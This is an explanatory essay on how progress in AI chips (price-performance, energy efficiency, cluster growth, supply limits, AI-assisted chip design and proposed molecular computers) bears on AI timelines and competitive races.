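# How Progress in Computing Hardware Affects AI Timelines and AI Races

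## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence runs on computer chips, which have been getting faster and cheaper for more than half a century. Since the late 1990s, a small group of writers has asked how this trend affects when advanced AI will arrive and how companies and governments will behave while building it. Advanced AI here means systems that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several of these writers concluded that better hardware makes AI easier to build but not easier to build safely.

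That answer rests on four claims. Writers tend to present them together, but each can be true while the others are false.

The timing claim is that better hardware brings advanced AI sooner than it would otherwise come. This is a comparison between fast and slow progress in chips, so it can hold even if advanced AI is a century away. The claim fails if something other than hardware determines when advanced AI arrives. For example, if advanced AI requires an idea nobody has had yet, a tenfold improvement in chips might not change the date at all.

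The brute-force claim is that better hardware reduces how much a developer needs to understand to build AI, and therefore favours brute-force development over safety-engineered development. Brute-force development means building AI by using compute for search or training, with little understanding of how the result works. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, or the hardware that supplies it. In safety-engineered development, builders choose methods that let them specify and check the system's goals and behaviour. The claim fails if extra compute helps safety-engineered development as much as it helps brute-force development.

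Compute overhang is existing hardware, beyond what the first system needs, that a new AI method could use immediately. The overhang claim is that better hardware leaves more of it. Suppose the first advanced system needs a thousand chips, and data centres already have a million suitable ones. Whoever controls those chips could run a thousand copies within days. If the first system needs nearly every chip its builder can get, there is no such reserve.

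The last claim, about competition, is that better hardware changes the number of competitors and the distance between them. It leaves open whether each would grow or shrink, because cheap chips might let small groups in, or the richest buyers might take most of the benefit.

All four claims appear in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the guide, the competition claim is specifically that more hardware gives small projects a better chance, and that small projects are less likely to care about safety. The guide sums up more hardware as seeming bad on balance, but lists as a counterpoint that a faster transition makes it more likely that a single actor ends up in charge, which Bostrom counted as an advantage. Whether a claim is true is therefore a separate question from whether its effects would be bad.

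The argument took shape in the 2000s among people who wrote about both AI and nanotechnology. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) argued that with more computing power, it takes less intelligence to build an AI but no less to work out how to make it benevolent. In *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology*, Michael Anissimov (2004) imagined designers using cheap nanocomputers to run unguided searches through AI designs. Nanocomputers are proposed machines whose working parts would be built to atomic precision.

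### What a chip does

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and rules for combining them with an input. Running a finished network is called inference. When someone types a question to a chatbot, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into numbers. A chip multiplies these numbers by the weights of the network's first layer, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which has its own weights. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

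Training sets the values of the weights. They start out random, so the network's output is noise. Developers feed in text whose continuation they already know, the chip does the same multiplications as in inference, and the training program measures how far the scores were from the right answer. The program then works backwards through the layers, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the network is good at predicting text and can do many other things. The developers chose the training method and the data, but they did not write the weights and can't tell what the network will do just by reading them.

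Each multiplication or addition along the way is a floating-point operation (FLOP), an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Passing a token through a simple network takes about two FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, because the backward step takes roughly twice as many as the forward one. For a network with 100 billion weights, processing one token therefore takes about 200 billion FLOP, and training on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, lists the training of xAI's Grok 4 as the largest run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

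FLOP measures an amount of computing work, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the rating of a good AI chip of the early 2020s, a single chip would need about 16,000 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A hundred thousand of these chips would need 58 days if they were never idle. In practice the run would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

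Spreading the work like this is possible because most of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on one another. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens, do thousands of them at the same time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the start of the present era of AI, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. They also point out that a developer can run many copies of a model once training is over. The overhang claim depends on this, since the chips used for months to train the model are then available to run those copies.

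### Price, energy and quantity

"Hardware progress" can mean several things, and they do not move together.

Price-performance is how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. A common version, used in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), divides a chip's peak FLOP/s by its inflation-adjusted purchase price and leaves out electricity and cooling. Price-performance differs from speed per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does roughly 200 times the work of Nvidia's P100, which launched in 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did at launch, so it does about 37 times as much work per dollar.

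The figure also depends on which price is used. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit margin. For Google's chips, it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. This probably makes Google's chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer. If Nvidia cut its margin, measured price-performance would rise even if the chips themselves didn't change.

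Numerical precision also complicates comparisons between chips. Our World in Data rates chips by their speed on 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, so that old and new hardware can be compared consistently. Newer chips often gain speed by using less precise numbers, and a 32-bit rating misses that gain. Epoch AI instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. Both methods are valid, but they can give different rates of progress for the same chips.

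Energy efficiency is FLOP/s per watt. Nvidia's H100 achieves up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. A site with 100 megawatts for its chips could therefore reach at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s with H100s, and chips twice as efficient would double that without more power. Energy efficiency may matter more than price to a developer that has plenty of money but must wait a long time for more electricity.

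Quantity is the total computing capacity of all existing chips, or of the chips one owner has. It can grow without any improvement in the chips, because factories can make more of them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. Most of that growth came from more electricity and more machines to use it. The rest, a factor of about 1.3 a year, came from better hardware.

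The four claims draw on different measures. Overhang depends on how many chips are already installed, while the price of new chips matters to a newcomer deciding whether to compete. A chip's usefulness depends on the speed of its memory and its links to other chips as well as on its peak operations. In an example from November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agentic inference (roughly, running models on long tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

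### Hardware, spending and algorithms

AI can also improve without better chips, because developers can spend more and researchers can find better methods. Algorithmic progress occurs when a new method reaches the same result with less compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in data quality and training techniques as sources of this progress, along with better algorithms in the narrow sense. To combine these factors with hardware progress in a single measure, analysts use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year.

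In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $100 million on chip time in the base year, when a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and so trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Three years later, a dollar buys twice as much computing, and the developer has raised more money and spends $300 million. Researchers have also found a method that achieves the same result with a quarter of the compute.

| What has changed | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Physical compute (FLOP) | Algorithmic gain | Effective compute (base-year FLOP) |
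|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base year) | $100 million | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10²⁶ |
| Hardware only | $100 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Spending only | $300 million | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Algorithms only | $100 million | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁶ | 4 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| All three | $300 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 4 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |

The gains multiply, so effective compute rises 24-fold. Better hardware contributed a factor of two, so without it the developer would still have had a 12-fold rise. Longer training runs count as spending here because the developer pays for chip time by the hour.

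Real figures also need to be broken down by cause. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) shows the compute used to train leading language models growing about 5-fold a year and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold, so most of the growth comes from higher spending. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price users pay to reach a given score on AI tests has fallen around five- to tenfold a year, and attributes this to economic forces as well as to more efficient hardware and algorithms.

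This calculation separates hardware, spending and algorithms more cleanly than is realistic. If chips become cheaper, training runs that were not worth their cost may become worthwhile, which increases spending. Cheaper chips also let researchers test more ideas, some of which lead to better algorithms. The factor of two in the example is therefore only the direct effect of hardware. It is hard to say how much of the remaining factor of twelve also comes from hardware, and much of the disagreement over the timing claim is about this question. The algorithmic gain is also simplified, since a method that saves three-quarters of the compute in a large model may save much less in a small one.

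### Timelines and races

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a particular level of ability. A useful timeline specifies the level and gives the probability of reaching it by a given date, for instance a 50% chance by 2040 of a system that can do any job now done at a desk. If the level isn't specified, two people who both expect "human-level AI by 2040" may mean different things. Timelines get shorter when the probability shifts towards earlier dates.

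Some early AI forecasts were mainly about hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and predicted that cheap computers would have the processing power and memory to match the brain in the 2020s. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He therefore also had to explain where the software would come from, since AI might not arrive as soon as the hardware was sufficient.

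Even the date when hardware matches a human's computing power can be uncertain. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a book on nanotechnology, conservatively estimates that power at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If computers double in speed every two years, they will reach the top of that range about 13 years after the bottom.

A race here means a contest in which each developer gains by finishing first and can move faster by cutting safety work. Both conditions are necessary, because developers would have little reason to hurry if the runner-up did as well as the winner, and they could not get ahead by skipping safety work if it took no time. The safety tax is the extra cost or delay of building a system safely.

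If the leading developer is six months ahead of its only rival and the safety tax, the extra time needed for safety work, is four months, the leader can do all of that work and still finish two months ahead, even if the rival does none. If cheaper chips help the rival more and shrink the lead to three months, a leader that does all its safety work finishes a month behind the rival. If cheaper chips instead stretch the lead to a year, the leader can do almost three times as much safety work and still win.

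## How fast computing hardware is improving, and why

A dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about two and a half times as much computing as a dollar spent at the start of 2023, after inflation. Epoch AI calculated this from sales of 24 kinds of chip, dividing the total computing power sold each quarter by what buyers paid for it. A trend line through the 12 quarters rises by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The trend is uncertain because there are so few quarters, and its 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%.

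Most of the improvement came after mid-2024. From 2023 until then, price-performance rose by only 6% a year, because buyers spent most of their money on the same Nvidia chips, the H100 and its variant the H200. Growth then sped up to roughly a doubling a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, which took nearly 80% of spending by the last quarter of 2025. Because growth was so uneven, the average rate depends a lot on how it is calculated. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%.

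Price-performance has improved more slowly over longer periods. It has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 overview, *What you need to know about AI chips*. The faster recent figure might mean that progress has sped up, or it might only reflect a measurement period that ends soon after a new generation of chips arrived. The second explanation seems likelier, since the overview treats Blackwell as a continuation of the older pattern.

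### Energy and memory

A watt is a joule per second, so a chip's FLOP/s per watt is the number of operations it performs per joule. Epoch AI estimates that this efficiency improves by about 40% a year in leading chips, and Rahman found that it doubles every two years, which is nearly the same rate. The true rate may be a little lower. Epoch AI's overview also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 29% a year, and its comparison of Nvidia's A100 (2020) and B200 (2024) chips shows a threefold gain, or 32% a year.

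Because energy efficiency and price-performance have improved at roughly the same rate, a dollar's worth of AI chips has drawn about the same power from one generation to the next. A company that doubles its spending on chips therefore needs about twice as much electricity, even if the new chips are more efficient.

Memory speed matters because a chip has to fetch the numbers it multiplies. Suppose a network has 100 billion weights, each taking one byte, and the chip's memory delivers 3 terabytes a second. Reading all the weights once takes about a thirtieth of a second. When the chip generates a reply for a single user, it reads them once for every token, so it can't produce more than about 30 tokens a second even if its arithmetic is instantaneous. If the chip generates replies for many users at the same time, it can use each reading for all of them, but memory bandwidth (how much data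 the memory can deliver per second) still often limits inference.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. Much of that growth is in the number of chips, but individual chips have also improved, in ways that price-performance figures can miss. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, but the 49% trend counts them as the same chip because sales figures don't separate them. For companies that mainly run models, hardware may have improved faster than that trend suggests.

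### Clusters and the world's total

Developers train leading models on clusters, which are thousands of chips wired together at one site. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025 and found that the computing speed of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year. Owners installed 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast as the year before. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year and power needs 2.0-fold. Price-performance, or speed per dollar, therefore improved by about 30% a year, close to the long-run rate for chips.

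These rates come from a trend through clusters that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Comparing only the fastest cluster at each date gives slower growth. In 2019 that was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which had 27,648 chips and needed 13 megawatts of power. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts and cost about $7 billion in hardware. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit, which is growth of about 1.9-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues also found several machines from 2017 and 2018 well above their trend line, and they estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the capacity they were looking for. Growth of 2.5-fold a year therefore reasonably describes the years when companies began buying clusters for commercial AI, but it may overstate growth over any longer period.

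The largest known site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Epoch AI reports that the record for a single site, by this measure, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The ratio between these growth rates, about 1.4, is what one would expect if chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year.

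Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. That total tripled during 2025. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running at the end of the year.

The amount of new computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Shipments of Google's TPU chips showed no lull. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according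 to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the average chip was about 20% more powerful.

### How much of the growth is hardware progress

Recent growth in AI computing power has come more from higher spending than from better chips. In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips grew 16-fold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. Price-performance grew 2.5-fold over the same period, so by the end buyers were adding about 40 times as much new computing power per quarter.

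A similar calculation works for leading language models. Their training compute has grown about fivefold a year and their training cost about 3.5-fold, which implies that price-performance has improved 1.43-fold a year. The cost of a training run depends on the value of the chips used and how long they are used. Epoch AI found from 38 models that the length of runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, so the remaining factor of 2.5 in cost growth comes from using more expensive collections of chips.

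The factors multiply, so the shares below are shares of the logarithm of the growth. The last column gives each factor's share of the roughly 10,000-fold increase in training compute since 2020 that Epoch AI reports.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth | Part of the 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips for a run of the same length | 2.5 | 57% | about 190-fold |
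| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% | about 7-fold |
| Price-performance | 1.43 | 22% | about 8-fold |
| Total | 5 | 100% | 10,000-fold |

Better hardware thus accounts for a bit more than a fifth of the growth. With a fixed budget and run length, a developer would have needed about four and a half years of chip improvements to get the fivefold increase that leading developers have been getting every year.

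Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute by physical cause, using models released since 2018. The speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. By this breakdown, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, though they also cost more.

An older estimate would imply a larger share for hardware. Ben Cottier and colleagues found that total training costs, including staff, grew 2.4-fold a year, which Pilz and colleagues compare with their own figure. Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so if costs grew only 2.4-fold, they leave a factor of 1.75 unexplained, or almost 40% of the growth. But price-performance measured over several years has grown only about 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, so part of the 1.75 probably comes from differences between the models in each sample. A fifth to a quarter is a better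 estimate of hardware's direct share.

Spending is still climbing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Training runs, on the other hand, can't keep getting longer for much more than another year. A developer that starts a run early commits itself to the chips and methods available then and misses later improvements. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so a developer that waits a year to start can do about 4.05 times as much useful work per day for the same money. A run that starts T years before the deadline then does work in proportion to T × 4.05⁻ᵀ. A larger T adds days but makes each day less productive, and the total work is greatest when T = 1/ln 4.05,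 which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate.

If training runs keep getting longer at the present rate, they will reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference by using more chips.

### Where the gains come from

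Chips do arithmetic with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. When manufacturers make transistors smaller, more of them fit on the same piece of silicon and each uses less energy. For decades this was the main reason computers improved, and transistor density is still one of the main sources of progress in AI chips. But little of the latest jump came from smaller transistors. Epoch AI notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both the H100 and Blackwell chips on close variants of the same process. Yet Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, does about 2.3 times as much work per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Most of that gain must have come from the chip's design, its packaging and Nvidia's pricing.

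Less precise arithmetic has been another large source of improvement. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, and as a rough rule a chip does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Neural networks still work well with shorter numbers, since a small rounding error in one of billions of weights seldom changes the output. Over the past decade AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 and sometimes 4. Going from 32 to 8 lets a chip do about four times as many operations, which over ten years is a gain of about 15% a year.

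Using shorter numbers leaves little room for further gains, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values and a 2-bit number only four. Epoch AI's overview concludes that chip designers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025. The 49% trend doesn't depend on these gains, because it doesn't rate a chip higher for using shorter numbers. Trends that count plain operations do include them, so those trends are more likely to slow down.

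Chip designers have also built circuits specifically for multiplying matrices, the large grids of numbers that account for most of the work in a neural network. A general-purpose processor fetches instructions, controls their execution and moves data for each small step. A tensor core, the unit that Nvidia builds into its AI chips to multiply matrices, multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, so more of the silicon and energy goes into arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which had no tensor cores. That is far more than the long-run trend would give in six years, and tensor cores are a large part of the reason. Designers can't repeat the gain from adding them for the first time, although they can still adjust the circuits as AI models change.

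Packaging is how manufacturers join the parts of a chip together. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked on top of each other. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes HBM as a compromise between SRAM, which is extremely fast but takes up a lot of room, and ordinary DRAM, which is cheap and dense but delivers data too slowly. TSMC uses a process called CoWoS to mount the HBM stacks right beside the processor, on a shared base with thousands of very short connections. Packaging also lets designers make a chip larger than a single piece of silicon can be. Each Blackwell chip, for example, has two large pieces of silicon that work as one.

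Networking does the same job between chips. During training, thousands of chips work on different batches of text and must regularly combine the weight changes they compute. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle, so adding chips without improving the network would lower the fraction of peak speed that a cluster achieves. That fraction doesn't seem to have fallen. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI has figures, it rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, although the sample is too small to show much more than that it didn't collapse.

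Data centres use some of their electricity for cooling and voltage conversion. The best sites have cut this waste so far that further savings improve energy efficiency by less than 5% a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. Almost all the improvement in the energy efficiency of clusters has come from replacing old chips with new ones.

### What limits supply

Better designs only help if manufacturers can make enough chips, and memory has been the tightest constraint. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 90% of its CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. Epoch AI infers that memory and packaging held back production that year. Chip designers could get more processor silicon by outbidding companies that make phones and laptops, but they could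 not get much more HBM or packaging that way because they already bought nearly all of it.

TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer as packaging became easier to get. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of all HBM rose from about 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025. HBM prices jumped in early 2026.

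Shortages can temporarily cancel out the benefit of better chips. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that rented chips were paying more for the same work, even though new chips were better value than old ones. The effect of hardware progress on AI depends on the price developers pay, and during a shortage chip makers and cloud companies keep more of the gain.

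Fabrication capacity is the next constraint, and it is hard to expand quickly. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processor silicon. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most HBM. To grow their share of processor silicon far beyond 12%, AI companies will need new factories and machines as well as capacity that would otherwise go to other buyers.

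Electricity may matter more in the long run. AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends up to 2025 continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They think developers could probably find the chips and the money, but that power will probably be the main obstacle, since no industrial site today uses close to 9 gigawatts. Developers might avoid this problem by spreading a training run over several sites.

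The power capacity of the largest sites has so far kept doubling about every year. Doubling at that rate from Colossus's 300 megawatts in March 2025 would give roughly 950 megawatts by November 2026, and the largest sites are now approaching a gigawatt. Plans for the next few years are less certain to continue these trends. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If the computing capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would be equivalent to about 6 million H100s by then, so another site would have to grow even faster than Hyperion to stay on trend.

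Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples, hold about 80% after five years. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than chip production. To keep production growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, even with better chips.

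### AI that improves hardware

Some AI systems already help design the chips that AI runs on. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described one, later named AlphaChip, in the *Nature* paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. AlphaChip does floorplanning, the stage of chip design that determines where each large block of circuitry goes. Good placement keeps wires short, which saves energy and time. A neural network places the blocks one at a time on an empty chip. A program then scores the finished layout for wire length and crowding, and training makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to good scores. The team reported that in under six hours AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google has since used it for several generations of TPU.

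Other chip designers doubted the comparison. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego rebuilt the method and tested it against commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. They reported in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) that these alternatives generally did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had skipped training the system on earlier chips, a central part of the method, and had given it far less computing power. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it produces usable layouts. It is harder to settle whether AlphaChip beats the best conventional tools, because outsiders can't run those tools on Google's confidential designs.

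AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on a wider range of problems. A language model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the system uses the best ones as starting points for further changes. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. That is a lot of hardware at Google's scale, but at the recent rate of improvement, chips gain 0.7% in price-performance in about a week. One-off savings like this would create a feedback loop only if AI kept finding more of them.

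In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation, describe three feedback loops through which AI could accelerate its own progress. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which improve AI and help it find still better ones. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. They argue that any of the loops could make progress accelerate, but that the two hardware loops would start more gradually than the software loop. Acceleration is not certain in any of them, because if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, AI may speed up chip research without making it keep accelerating.

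The delays depend on what has to happen after someone has a good idea. New software can run on existing chips immediately, although training a new model with it may take months. A new chip design has to be manufactured. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor silicon about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. Installation can add between a few weeks and three months. Designing and testing the chip takes additional time, which AI might shorten. The chip-production loop is even slower because it needs new buildings, machines and power supplies. A gigawatt-scale data centre alone takes about two years to build. Even if an AI designed a much better chip in an afternoon, the first ones would take about four months to arrive, and the supply of memory and packaging would limit their number.

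## Molecular and nanoscale computers

In 2004, Anissimov warned that cheap computing would lead to dangerous AI. He was thinking of a machine, not yet built, with moving parts the size of molecules. It would work much like a mechanical calculator and use very little energy.

The idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), he argued that chemists who learned to design proteins could use them to make machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. He expected this to lead to great advances in computing. He developed the idea in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). The computers depend on atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed method in which nanoscale machines would place molecules exactly where a design requires.

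### Rod logic

Drexler's computer uses rods about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide, which slide in channels inside a solid housing. Each rod has two positions, one for 0 and one for 1. A clock mechanism pushes and pulls the rods in a fixed order.

The basic part is a NAND gate, which has two inputs and outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone. In rod logic, two input rods cross an output rod at right angles, and all three have knobs. An input rod's knob blocks the output rod when the input is 0 and leaves it free to move when the input is 1.

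The clock first moves the two input rods into position, then pulls on the output rod through a spring. If either input is 0, a knob holds the output rod in the position that stands for 1, and the spring stretches instead. If both inputs are 1, the output rod slides to the position that stands for 0. The output rod is also an input to later gates, where its knobs block or free other rods. Once those gates have finished, the clock lets the output rod return and then the input rods, recovering most of the energy in the springs.

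*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives the figures for Drexler's benchmark processor. It has a million gates and 10,000 one-bit registers. It fits in a cube 400 nanometres on a side, smaller than most bacteria, and performs about a billion operations a second on 60 nanowatts. A typical desktop computer in 1998 performed about 100 million operations a second.

The design's main advantages are its small size and efficiency. Freitas expects electronic devices of the same size to be perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, because mechanical signals can't travel faster than sound does in the material (about 10,000 metres a second in diamond) and atomic nuclei are much heavier than electrons.

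Heat also makes the rods jiggle, so a rod will occasionally be out of place when another rod reads it. Drexler aimed for one error in 10¹² operations. If that applies to each gate, a million gates running a billion times a second would make 1,000 errors every second. Merkle (1991) replied in *Reliability of nanocomputers* that this rate was only a design target and that parts twice as big would be twice as stiff. Stiffness strongly affects the error rate because large thermal displacements are much rarer than small ones. If the parts tolerated the same displacement as before, doubling the stiffness would cut the error rate to about one in 10²³ operations, or one error every few years for the same million gates.

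### Links and joints

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simpler machine whose logic uses only stiff bars and the joints on which they turn, with no sliding rods, springs or gears. In a molecular version, the bars could be carbon nanotubes and each joint could turn on single chemical bonds.

One of its two main components is a lock, which has two four-sided frames with joints at the corners and a link that connects them. Each frame can stand upright for 0 or lean over for 1. When one frame leans, it tilts the link to an angle at which the link can't swing with the other frame. The other frame then jams, so only one frame can be at 1 at a time.

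The other component is a balance, a bar with a joint in the middle and a joint at each end that connects it to a lock. An input first sets one of the locks, which stops that end of the bar from moving. The clock then pushes the middle of the bar. Only the other end is free to move, so it passes the movement to the next part of the circuit. The input therefore determines which of two paths the signal takes. Merkle and colleagues show how to combine locks and balances to make a NAND gate, a memory and every other part of a general-purpose computer.

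They designed a molecular lock with 120,695 atoms. From earlier simulations of a joint, they calculate that friction would dissipate about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per joint at 100 million cycles a second, and about ten times that for the whole lock. These figures depend on building the lock at molecular scale. They estimate that a chip 2.8 centimetres square, built from the two-micrometre parts that commercial factories can make, could hold the mechanical equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971.

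### The Landauer limit and reversible computing

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum amount of heat that a computer must release when it erases information. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin.

Drexler's register is a convenient way to derive the limit. A tiny ball sits in one half of a chamber or the other, with a barrier between them, and its position stands for 0 or 1. To erase the bit, the clock lowers the barrier so that the ball wanders through the whole chamber. A rod then pushes the ball into the half that stands for 0. The ball is in constant thermal motion, so it pushes back on the rod like a gas with a single molecule. The pressure of that gas in a volume v is kT/v. Slowly squeezing it from volume V to V/2 therefore takes work equal to

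∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V = kT ln V − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, all of which ends up as heat. Pushing the ball faster takes more work.

The minimum applies only to operations that lose information. Erasure loses information because it leaves the register at 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. A gate that discards its inputs also loses information, since a NAND output of 1 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

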